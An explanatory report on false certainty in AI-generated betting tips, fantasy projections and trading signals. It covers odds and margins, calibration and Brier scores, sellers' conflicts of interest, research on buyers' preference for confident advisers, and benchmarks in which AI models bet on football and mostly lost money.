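# False certainty in AI predictions sold to bettors, fantasy players and small investors

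## How tips and trading signals are priced, sold and checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce forecasts about sport and financial markets for ordinary bettors, fantasy sports players and small investors. Some are tips, which recommend a particular bet. Others recommend real athletes for a fantasy player's imaginary team, which scores points from those athletes' statistics. Trading signals recommend buying or selling a particular asset at a particular time. False certainty means presenting a forecast, or a record of past forecasts, as more reliable than the evidence supports. Spotting it takes some arithmetic about odds and some knowledge of who pays the seller.

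The tipping app *BetAI* offers football, basketball and tennis tips from "advanced AI prediction" and invites readers of its App Store listing to "start winning". An App Store reviewer of another app relies on its player projections to build a daily fantasy team each week and decide whom to start. A trading signal can be just an instruction to buy a currency at 100 and sell if it rises to 101 or falls to 96. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that most AI betting start-ups work from publicly available data and only a few take bets themselves.

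### Odds, margin and edge

Decimal odds give the amount a bookmaker pays back, stake included, for each unit staked on a winning bet. At odds of 1.909, a winning $100 bet returns $190.90. American bookmakers write the same odds as -110, because the bettor risks $110 to win $100. The implied probability is one divided by the decimal odds, here 52.4%.

If a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.909 on both sides of an even contest, the implied probabilities add up to 104.8%. Real probabilities add up to 100%, so the extra 4.8% is the bookmaker's margin. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, warns that people use the word "vig" inconsistently. Some mean this margin, and others mean the share of the stakes that the bookmaker keeps, which is slightly smaller. If two people stake $110 each on opposite sides, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps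 $10, or 4.5% of the stakes.

The implied probability is also the break-even rate, so a bettor at -110 must win 52.4% of bets to avoid losing money. The edge, or expected profit per unit staked, is the true probability of winning multiplied by the decimal odds, minus one. At -110, a bettor who picks sides by tossing a coin has an edge of minus 4.5%.

| Decimal odds | US odds | Break-even rate | Example win rate | Profit per $100 staked |
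|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | -400 | 80% | 76% | -$5 |
| 1.909 | -110 | 52.4% | 52.4% | $0 |
| 3.00 | +200 | 33.3% | 36% | +$8 |

A tipster with a higher win rate can sound better and still make followers less money. One who is right 76% of the time at decimal odds of 1.25 loses followers 5% of everything they stake, while one who is right 36% of the time at odds of 3.00 earns them 8%. Anyone can raise their win rate by tipping more heavy favourites, which win often but pay little.

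In real records, win rate and profit are only loosely connected. WalterPicks reports in *How Our Prop Picks Work* that 57.1% of its picks won in 2023, for a profit of 45.87 units (a unit is a bettor's standard stake), and 56.4% won in 2024, for a profit of 23 units. The profit halved although the win rate fell by less than a percentage point. At odds of -110 and one unit a bet, the profits would have been about 25 and 22 units, so the 2023 winners must have carried longer odds or larger stakes.

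Trading signals have the same problem, even without a bookmaker. Suppose a signal is to buy at 100, then sell at 101 for a profit or at 96 for a loss. If the price moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall, it reaches 101 before 96 four times in five, so a seller with no skill can advertise that 80% of signals win. Each losing trade costs four times what a winning trade earns, so followers on average break even before trading costs and lose money after them. In fantasy contests, the operator's fee has the same effect as a bookmaker's margin. If two players each pay $10 to enter and the winner collects $18, a player must win 55.6% of contests to break even.

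### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Nobody can check this from one match, since a 60% favourite often loses. Checking it takes a long run of forecasts, all written down beforehand.

Calibration alone is of little use to a bettor. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, scored a forecaster for Italian league football that used only the long-run frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins. Its probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished one match from another.

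The Brier score takes account of both qualities. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term measures the event's unpredictability, which no forecaster can remove. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any exaggeration makes the score worse on average.

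*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) scores football forecasts by adding up the squared errors on the home win, the draw and the away win. A perfect forecast scores 0, equal thirds score 0.667 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. If a match's true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, a forecast that gives those chances scores 0.62 on average. A forecast that inflates the home win to 90%, with 5% for each of the others, averages 0.865, which is worse than equal thirds, a forecast that requires no knowledge of either team.

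Accuracy, the share of results called correctly, is a weaker guide to profit. In *Wages of wins*, Zimmermann (2017) tested prediction models against the betting odds for three American sports competitions and found that high accuracy did not guarantee a high pay-out, because the pay-out also depended on which matches a model got right. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) describes work by Walsh and Joshi in which a model tuned for calibration earned average returns about 70% higher than one tuned for accuracy. This is a single comparison, and the gap may differ in other sports.

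### Why the market price is a demanding benchmark

Betting odds contain a forecast. Removing the bookmaker's margin turns each price into a probability, and people have staked money at those prices with access to league tables, injury news and published statistics. The closing price, the last one before the event starts, also reflects the latest news.

Pitcan measured how hard this forecast is to improve by fitting a standard model, which estimates each club's attacking and defensive strength from past goals, to nineteen seasons of Italy's Serie A and testing it on the 2,660 matches of the last seven. The model was right in 53.4% of those matches, compared with 54.8% for the closing price, 40.6% for always backing the home side and one in three for blind guessing.

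Pitcan then looked for the blend of the model's and the market's probabilities that forecast best, and found that the best weight on the model was zero. A second model, built on shots on target, improved on the goals model, but its best weight was also zero when blended with the market's probabilities. The test covered one league with a busy betting market, and neither model had information about individual players. Pitcan expects any remaining edge to come from private information, such as training data or player availability, which a seller working from public statistics does not have.

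Chatbots have come closer to matching the closing odds. Schröder and colleagues collected forecasts from seven large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. With web search on, two hours before kick-off, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498 for the closing odds, a gap that luck could easily produce over 104 matches. The other six scored between 0.500 and 0.529.

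A bettor whose probabilities only match the market's can still expect to lose money on every bet, because each one includes a margin. It is also unclear how independent the models' forecasts were of the market. With search on, their written explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often than with search off. The explanations don't show what changed the forecasts, but a model that repeats the odds it reads will score about as well as the odds. Pitcan similarly criticises football researchers for feeding bookmakers' odds into a model and then crediting the model for approaching the bookmakers' accuracy.

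Betting prices contain errors. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examines sports prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an outcome happens. Shortly before expiry, contracts priced near zero paid out less often than their prices implied, and contracts priced near one paid out more often. An error helps a bettor only if it is larger than the cost of betting. A bias among the public also doesn't prove that prices are wrong. Dmochowski found that the public leaned heavily towards favourites in 1,139 Major League Baseball games, but detected no matching distortion in the bookmakers' prices.

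### Who gains when the customer wins

Subscriptions are the simplest arrangement. Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Influencers Are Unstoppable. Can Gamblers Trust Them?* describes a tipster who charges $20 a month, and *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* lists AI services at $30 and $77. The seller collects the fee whether the tips win or lose, and benefits from a customer's winnings only if they lead the customer to renew. Rob Minnick, a recovering gambling addict who now makes videos about addiction, told Front Office Sports that the seller's main concern is keeping clients paying every month. Customers also have to win enough to cover the fee. A bettor who places twenty $50 bets a month and pays $77 for advice needs a 7.7% return on those bets to break even, which at odds of -110 means winning 56.4% of them.

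Many tips are free because a bookmaker pays for them. Publishers and tipsters who earn money by sending customers to a bookmaker or broker are called affiliates. Some affiliates receive a fixed sum for each new customer ($50 in one deal that Front Office Sports describes) and then have no stake in whether the customer wins.

Other bookmakers pay affiliates a share of what the customers they refer lose. *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024), a study for Australian governments, found that this is the most common model and that affiliates typically receive 25% to 40% of each customer's lifetime losses. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, likewise says in *Role of affiliate services in promoting illegal online gambling in Australia* (2022) that gambling affiliates often earn directly from the losses of the people they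 refer. An affiliate paid this way earns less when its tips are good. Hing and colleagues add that bettors usually can't tell, because affiliates seldom disclose the arrangement.

Better Collective, a large Danish affiliate that launched an AI betting product called Playbook in September 2025, has a conflict of interest because its income falls when the customers it refers to bookmakers have a good month. According to its *Q3 report 2025* (2025), "player-friendly results" that September cut its quarterly revenue by about €10 million compared with a year earlier. Of the 279,000 new customers it sent to bookmakers that quarter, 81% came under revenue-share contracts. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a deliberate move to such contracts in North America, and according to its *Q1 report 2026* (2026), Playbook has since become the exclusive betting product on the social network X worldwide.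 None of this is evidence that Playbook gives bad tips.

Bookmakers also run their own assistants, such as FanDuel's AceAI, which helps customers put together bets on several outcomes at once. The company helping to build a bet must therefore also pay out if it wins. Dmochowski calculates that, at odds of -110, a bookmaker's expected profit on each dollar bet is 1.909*Q* − 0.909, where *Q* is the share of the money on the losing side. That is 4.5 cents when the money is evenly split, and each further percentage point on the losing side adds 1.9 cents. A bookmaker can profit when some customers win, because other customers' losses cover the payouts, but not when its customers win as a group. Dmochowski also derives conditions under which a bookmaker and a small bettor both expect to profit from the same price.

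Some brokers are paid per trade, through a commission or the gap between their buying and selling prices, so they earn the same whether a customer's trade makes or loses money. Their income depends on how often customers trade, so a stream of signals is worth money to them even if the signals have no predictive value. Other brokers take the other side of their customers' trades and gain when the customers lose.

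Sellers who stake their own money on their tips gain when the tips win. Isaac Rose-Berman, a professional bettor, told Front Office Sports that betting influencers may also make money this way, but don't need to in order to earn a living.

### Three forms of false certainty

A seller can inflate the probability of a single event by giving a bet a higher chance than the evidence supports, or by calling it a "lock", betting slang for a sure thing. One result can't show that the probability was inflated, but a bettor can quickly check the claim against the odds. A seller who gives a 70% chance to a bet at odds of 1.909 is claiming an expected profit of 34% of the stake. In a market where a sound statistical model adds no information to the closing odds, an edge that large is far more likely to come from an error in the forecast than from an error in the odds.

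Brett Abarbanel, who directs a gambling research institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Front Office Sports that many tipsters publish only their wins and exaggerate their winning percentages. An accurate count of wins can also mislead. SportsLine's *2026 NFL player props, odds, betting lines* advertises that the company's AI has "nailed more than 2,000" top-rated picks since the start of the 2023 season. The claim omits the number of losing picks and the odds. At -110, a bettor with 2,000 winners loses money if there are more than 1,818 losers. Hypothetical performance, which is calculated for a strategy without staking money on it, can also inflate a record because the seller can try many strategies on old data and publish the best.

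Sellers can publish complete records, including their losses. WalterPicks announced in *Our Prop Picks Lost Money This Year…* that its 2025 picks had 126 winners and 125 losers and lost 11.51 units, its first losing season in seven by its own account. But even an honest record can be weak evidence of skill. From 2023 to 2025, WalterPicks won 449 of 820 bets, or 54.8%. If every bet had been at -110, a tipster who only breaks even in the long run would do at least that well by luck roughly one time in ten. Proofing, which means lodging each tip with an independent party before the event, stops a seller from rewriting the record afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck in a sample of 820 bets.

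A tip that doesn't state the minimum acceptable odds can lead to a bad bet even when its forecast is accurate. Favourites that win 76% of the time, for example, lose money at odds of 1.25. The omission matters most when odds move after the seller publishes the tip. A team with a 52% chance of winning is a good bet at odds of 2.00, with an edge of 4%. If the odds have fallen to 1.909 by the time a follower reaches the bookmaker, the edge is minus 0.7%. A follower who was told only which team to back has no way of knowing that the bet is no longer worth making.

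## Why buyers reward confident forecasters

Many people take a forecaster's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched the results reasonably well, and the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them confidence affected how much the students thought an adviser knew. According to Wake Forest University (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and made the same number of correct calls, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

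A seller who knows this has a reason to exaggerate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers deliberately overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. How much they benefit depends on what customers are paying for and whether they can detect the exaggeration.

### Pay for accuracy and pay for subscriptions

Suppose a team has a true 55% chance of winning, and a customer pays a tipster $100 for each forecast, minus $100 times the forecast's Brier score.

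| Stated chance | Expected Brier score | Average pay per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | $75.00 |
| 55% | 0.2475 | $75.25 |
| 80% | 0.31 | $69.00 |
| 100% | 0.45 | $55.00 |

No other figure earns more than the true one, so this tipster has a financial reason to be honest.

Subscribers pay the same fee however accurate the forecasts are. Suppose two tipsters sell the same tips for $20 a month, but one states honest probabilities and the other exaggerates them. If 300 customers split as the students did, 200 would choose the exaggerator, who would collect $4,000 a month while the honest tipster collected $2,000. The students were answering a hypothetical question about stocks, so real bettors might split differently. But any preference for confidence makes exaggeration profitable until customers notice the exaggeration.

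A short trial is unlikely to show buyers that a tipster has overstated his accuracy. A tipster who is right 55% of the time gets at least four of five tips right about 26% of the time, which would seem to confirm a claim of 80%. Three winners out of five wouldn't refute the claim either, because a 55% tipster is only 1.6 times as likely to get that result as a genuine 80% one. Fifty tips would usually be enough to distinguish the two, because a 55% tipster would get 35 or more right only about 2% of the time, and an 80% tipster would get fewer than 35 right about 3% of the time. By then, a customer who received one tip a week would have paid about $230 in fees. Finding out whether a 55% tipster beats the 52.4% break-even rate at odds of -110 takes well over 1,000 bets.

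Paying forecasters for accuracy can still encourage exaggeration if the reward goes to whoever does best. Steve LeCompte, who summarises investment research for the website CXO Advisory, describes a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition among Forecasters*. The paper uses game theory to argue that forecasters who want to beat their rivals have good reason to state extreme probabilities.

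Suppose, for example, that two tipsters both know a team has a 55% chance of winning, and the one with the lower Brier score on that match takes the prize. If both state 55%, they split it. If one states 60% instead, that tipster takes the whole prize whenever the team wins, which is 55% of the time. The other then does better by stating an even higher number, and both keep raising their forecasts until they reach 100%.

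Philip Tetlock, a researcher who ran forecasting tournaments, says that seriously overconfident forecasters get terrible accuracy scores. But he also says that the media flock to political pundits who project confidence and back it with a powerful story (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

### Competition between advisers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested what happens when advisers compete for buyers. In one experiment, advisers competed with other sellers. In another, the researchers paired each adviser with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition still led to overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

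A 2009 New Scientist article, reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, described how Moore's market worked. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when guessers could only choose whether to buy from a single adviser.

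Every adviser has to seem worth the price, but one with three rivals also has to seem surer than they do. Tips and trading signals have many sellers, so the version with four advisers is closer to the real market.

Following the most confident person is often sensible. Moore pointed out that confidence and expertise tend to go together, since people give narrower ranges when answering questions about familiar subjects. That link weakens when advisers can choose how sure to sound and earn more by sounding surer.

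Some buyers are also suspicious of high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think more reflectively judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain, but football matches and share prices rarely are. A tipster who promises sure winners may therefore put off careful customers and be left with those least likely to check the results. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people do not necessarily think less of advice that includes a probability, so an honest tipster may not have to sound hesitant.

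The advisers in Price and Stone's experiments and in Moore's market were real or fictional people. Buyers may react differently to an AI service that states the same probabilities.

### Followers of sports pundits and stock pickers

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, looked for a preference for confidence outside the laboratory. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected over a billion tweets containing team names, nicknames or city names, and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the strength of the wording, so a prediction that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but a prediction that it would "beat" the other did not. They estimated how an account's popularity was related to its confidence and accuracy, allowing for its age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users.

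Among professional pundits, predicting every playoff game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, while constant confidence was associated with almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Television networks and newspapers don't decide which amateurs get an audience, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public.

Neither group predicted well. The science news site Science 2.0 reports that the professionals were right 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, although the professionals had a higher confidence rating (0.480 against 0.313). Smith and Wooten's sample of well-known accounts includes the sports broadcaster Mike Greenberg, who made 13 predictions. Of these, 53% were confident and 15% were correct.

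These figures don't prove that confident wording attracted the followers. Accounts gather followers over years, and the predictions covered only a few weeks, so many followers probably arrived before the predictions were made. People may also follow confident pundits because they are funnier or more opinionated. Following an account is free, so the results don't show how much anyone would pay for confidence. Still, confident wording is an easy way for pundits to seek more followers, even if the true effect is much smaller than 17%, because any pundit can write "destroy" instead of "beat", but none can achieve perfect accuracy at will.

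Researchers can measure stock pickers' skill in money. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network where investors share ideas for free. LeCompte, summarising an earlier version of the paper, gives the sample period as July 2013 to January 2017. Kakhbod and colleagues estimated the return from following each person's advice, beyond what the risk of the stocks would explain. Because a lucky streak can look like skill, they used a statistical model that treats each measured return as random luck plus a true level of skill, which can be positive, zero or negative.

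The study classed 28% of the posters as skilled, and their advice led to excess returns of up to 2.6% a month. Another 17% had no skill. The remaining 55% were "antiskilled", and following their advice earned 2.3% a month less than the risk would justify.

The skilled posters had fewer followers and posted less often than the others. They mostly stayed neutral about stocks, while the less skilled were persistently too optimistic. The antiskilled tended to favour stocks that had just risen, and the less skilled as a whole were most active around price peaks, shortly before prices fell.

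This study shows that an audience can grow around bad advice. It doesn't show that confidence drew the followers, because optimism and frequent posting aren't the same as stated confidence. The result also may not hold on every platform. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that selects its contributors, in which 56% of authors predicted stock returns correctly.

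### When errors cost a forecaster credibility

Reputation ought to limit exaggeration, because a tipster who promises 80% accuracy and delivers 55% will eventually disappoint customers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested this in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) with 184 people, who estimated ten strangers' weights from photographs and could earn lottery tickets for accuracy. Each person received advice from one of four fictional advisers, two very confident (95% on average) and two hesitant (30%). In each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five.

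Participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They then saw five more, with advice but no confidence ratings or feedback, and rated the adviser at the end. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. Sah and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Tenney and others on fictional eyewitnesses, in which an error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but hurt a hesitant witness's less.

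These confident advisers were much easier to catch than an exaggerating tipster would be. A tipster who is right 55% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting five tips in a row wrong.

In a second experiment, Sah and colleagues made feedback on the adviser's accuracy either unavailable or costly. Under these conditions, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying data on that adviser's past performance. A confident tipster may therefore face fewer checks than a hesitant one, which is the opposite of what the reputation argument requires.

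Reputation had a weaker effect in Moore's weight-guessing market. In later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. The guessers chose among four advisers, whereas participants in the experiments by Sah and colleagues judged only one, and a confident rival may make past errors easier to overlook. Big Think describes a similar result in a paper by Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore, in which overconfident people kept an advantage even after others learned that their confidence was unearned.

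### What tip markets lack

Reputation works best when buyers get clear feedback, deal with the same seller repeatedly and can see a full record. A sports tip has a quick and public result, but many investment forecasts don't. Smith and Wooten studied sport because a stock pundit can always say that people haven't waited long enough. A pundit can say this about a prediction that a share will "soar", but not about a trading signal with fixed prices for taking a profit or a loss.

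Sellers don't always need repeat customers. An affiliate who earns a fixed sum per new customer keeps the money even if that customer never reads another tip. If a monthly subscriber cancels after a bad run, the seller can replace them with someone who hasn't seen the losses.

Even people who use the same rain forecaster every day, and can see for free whether it rained, need a full record to judge its accuracy. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts from the broadcaster's website with hourly rainfall data for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. When the website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

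There were about 117 of these forecasts for each place. Rain followed about six of them, compared with the 23 or so expected if the chance had really been 20%. Someone who wrote down every forecast could have spotted the difference, but few people would do that. The website didn't keep its old forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to record them daily. Users also had some reason to trust the website, because its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

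The website's long-range forecasts were overconfident. For eight and nine days ahead, it gave a 0% or 60% chance of rain nearly 40% of the time and seldom gave 50%. Its average Brier score (lower is better) for eight days ahead was 0.188, while giving the overall frequency of rain as the forecast every day would have scored 0.167.

Bickel and Kim attribute these errors to the forecasting procedure and don't suggest a commercial motive. The human forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the chance of rain to match. The software seemed to treat all forecasts below 30% as nearly equivalent because they all counted as dry. The long-range figures came from computer systems, and people rarely edited them. A company can thus publish false certainty without intending to mislead anyone, much as training can make a chatbot overconfident.

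Besides hiding their losing tips, tipsters can run several accounts, promote the one with the best record and abandon the others. If a tipster with a 55% success rate runs four accounts with unrelated tips, there is a 69% chance that at least one account wins four or more of its first five tips.

Kakhbod and colleagues found that StockTwits users could have identified skilled posters, though imperfectly, from how often each one posted and what kinds of stocks they favoured. Users seemed to underuse this public information or ignore it.

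## What happened when AI models bet and traded

Many of the AI models that researchers have tested as bettors and traders lost money, and those that made a profit did so over periods too short to distinguish skill from luck. The researchers record losing bets and trades as well as winning ones, whereas many tipsters publish only their winners.

### A simulated Premier League season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models by having them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each model started with a bankroll (money set aside for betting), which the paper scales to £100,000. On each of 120 matchdays, the model received the fixtures and closing odds, then wrote and ran its own code to estimate probabilities. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether the match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. After the matches, it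 received the results and new player statistics. The models had league results since 1993 but no internet access, and each went through the season five times.

The odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill would lose about 5% of the money staked. The models also had to place at least one bet every matchday, because otherwise they could have protected their money by not betting. This rule cost them very little, since a one-penny bet was enough.

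The models' task was to make the bankroll grow as fast as possible over the long run. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly rule, a 1956 formula for choosing stakes with that aim. If *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit per unit staked on a winning bet (the decimal odds minus one), the rule is to stake this fraction of the bankroll:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

The numerator is the edge, so a bettor without an edge stakes nothing. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *rf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Because bets compound, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, *p* log(1 + *rf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). The Kelly fraction maximizes that average.

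The rule works only if the probability is right. Suppose a bettor has a true 55% chance of winning each bet at odds of 1.909, and wins 55 of 100 bets.

| Probability used | Staking rule | Share of bankroll staked | £100,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Kelly | 5.5% | £115,000 |
| 60% | Kelly | 16% | £69,000 |
| 60% | A quarter of Kelly | 4% | £114,000 |

Overstating the probability of winning by five percentage points nearly triples the Kelly stake and turns a profit into a heavy loss, even though every bet has an edge. Many professionals therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Someone who follows tips with exaggerated probabilities can also lose money by staking too much, even if the tips are good.

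All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs ended in profit. The returns below are changes in the bankroll over the whole season, not profits per pound staked.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -7.9% | +34.1% | -32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -11.2% | +21.5% | -44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | -51.6% | -14.3% | -100% | 17.3% |
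| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -66.0% | +33.7% | -100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | -89.6% | -77.7% | -100% | 12.7% |

Six runs lost the entire bankroll. Some of the losses came from careless staking. Nine of the 25 runs placed bets without a principled way of setting stakes. One Kimi run had a correct Kelly function for sizing bets in its code but never used it. That run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

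Poor forecasts caused more of the harm. Grady and colleagues compared the models with the market odds using log loss, a score that punishes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. On the bets they placed, all five models scored worse than the odds. The choice of matches can add to this problem. A model bets on a match when its probability is higher than the one implied by the odds, and these are often the matches where the model is most wrong.

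Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the data contained no Premier League matches for the club. An apparent edge on a Luton match was therefore likely to be an error. One GLM-5 run identified this problem on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two newly promoted clubs. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling promoted teams.

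Most models also tested strategies on past seasons before betting. These strategies often showed a profit in the tests but not in the new season. A seller who asks an AI model to devise a betting system could easily get an impressive hypothetical record this way, and might sincerely believe it.

One GPT-5.4 run did better. After reviewing its results, the model concluded that it had no edge and bet only pennies for the rest of the season.

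### Whether a better strategy would have won

The strategy score in the table comes from a 52-point rubric that Grady and colleagues drew up with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. It awards points for practices such as staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, treating promoted teams separately and allowing for the risk of false positives. The best model earned about a quarter of the points.

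When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers instead did not help. The models could therefore have done better with the data they had, but even with the rubric, Claude still lost money on average.

A person with two years' experience of building football models scored 73.1% on the rubric and made a 5.1% profit. This is weak evidence that people can beat these odds, because the profit came from only 39 bets and, by the person's own probabilities, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. An AI researcher with no betting background lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model from the 1990s lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

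Grady and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They tested one season of a league whose odds are among the hardest to beat. The closing odds may have reflected line-up news that the models did not have. Teams of AI agents might do better than single agents, but one GPT-5.4 run already cost about $2,000. Bookmakers' margins ranged from 2% to 7%, so a bettor who looked for the best prices would have had a smaller margin to overcome.

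Another limitation is that the season had finished before the models' training data ended. That data may have included some of the results, which should have helped the models. In its reasoning before one match, GPT-5.4 wrote the correct score, Burnley 0 Manchester City 3, then wrote that it had to rely on its statistical model instead. The researchers had told the models to bet by rules and found no sign that they were using remembered results. If remembered results did influence the bets, they were not enough to make the betting profitable.

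The results also varied a lot from run to run. When Grady and colleagues built simulated seasons by resampling Claude Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third ended in profit. A seller with a similar system would have about a one in three chance of a profitable season to advertise.

### Four chatbots at the 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI assistants on the tournament's 104 matches. The researchers questioned the assistants roughly a day before each match, so they couldn't have remembered the result. Each assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The researchers used the ordinary consumer versions, so the test resembles what a bettor gets by asking a chatbot.

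The four assistants agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. None beat the market's Brier score of 0.469, although Claude and Grok came very close at 0.471. On log loss, Grok beat the market by 0.004 and Claude by 0.001, but these differences mean little over 104 matches.

Their betting results were much further apart.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes | Bets against the market's favourite |
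|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | -$275 | -18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 0% |

The simple rule in the last row uses no AI. Favourites did unusually well at this World Cup, where those with an implied probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. Grok backed the favourite in all but five matches and earned almost the same rate of return as the simple rule, but made a smaller profit because it staked less. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite more than half the time, and lost 24% of what it staked on those bets. The order might have been reversed in a tournament with more upsets.

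Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market lost money for all four assistants, but their table shows that Grok made 33% on its five bets of this kind. Five bets are far too few to prove whether such betting makes or loses money.

### Why one tournament can't show betting skill

Luck could explain the profit from backing every favourite. The winning favourites paid average odds of about 1.61. At odds of 1.60, with a 60% chance of winning, the return on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 78% of the stake. Over 104 equal bets, luck can move the average return by 15 percentage points either way. A return of 10% is therefore consistent with a true average return anywhere from -5% to +25%, and a bettor with no skill should expect roughly -5% after the bookmaker's margin.

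A real edge of 3% would be valuable, but it would take about 2,700 such bets, or 26 World Cups' worth, to distinguish it from zero with reasonable confidence.

The profit on favourites also depended on a few matches. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same tournament and found that the bookmaker's favourite won 67 matches, or 64.4%. In the data from Ding and colleagues, the favourite won 71. The two groups probably took their favourites from different odds, which would change the favourite only when the teams were almost evenly matched. If those matches had odds of about 2.50, four fewer winners would have cut the $1,041 profit by $1,000.

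The odds that Ding and colleagues used could also have made the assistants' results look better than they were. The odds were mostly one bookmaker's opening odds, and the assistants made their forecasts later, with newer information. A bettor would have had to accept whatever odds were available by then.

### What the other World Cup tests found

The six models in Wang and colleagues' test ran at their highest reasoning settings and could search the web before each match. They called 63.9% of results correctly, slightly less than the 64.4% for always choosing the favourite. The two figures were likely to be close, since the models chose the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. A majority vote among the models was right 65.4% of the time, a gain of only one or two matches.

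Schröder and colleagues, whose best model matched the closing odds, also found that their seven models gave very similar forecasts. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and averaging all seven improved the Brier score by only 0.005. A bettor who gets the same recommendation from several chatbots therefore learns little more than one chatbot could have told them. In the eight matches that all four assistants got wrong in the test by Ding and colleagues, every assistant had chosen the favourite.

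Two tests on the same football matches ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best Brier score of the four assistants that Ding and colleagues tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst. In Schröder and colleagues' forecasts from a day before kick-off, Gemini came first of seven and Claude came sixth. The two studies used different prompts and software, and none of the differences between models in Schröder and colleagues' test was statistically significant. A seller who boasts of using the top-ranked model for football is therefore relying on a ranking that may change in the next test.

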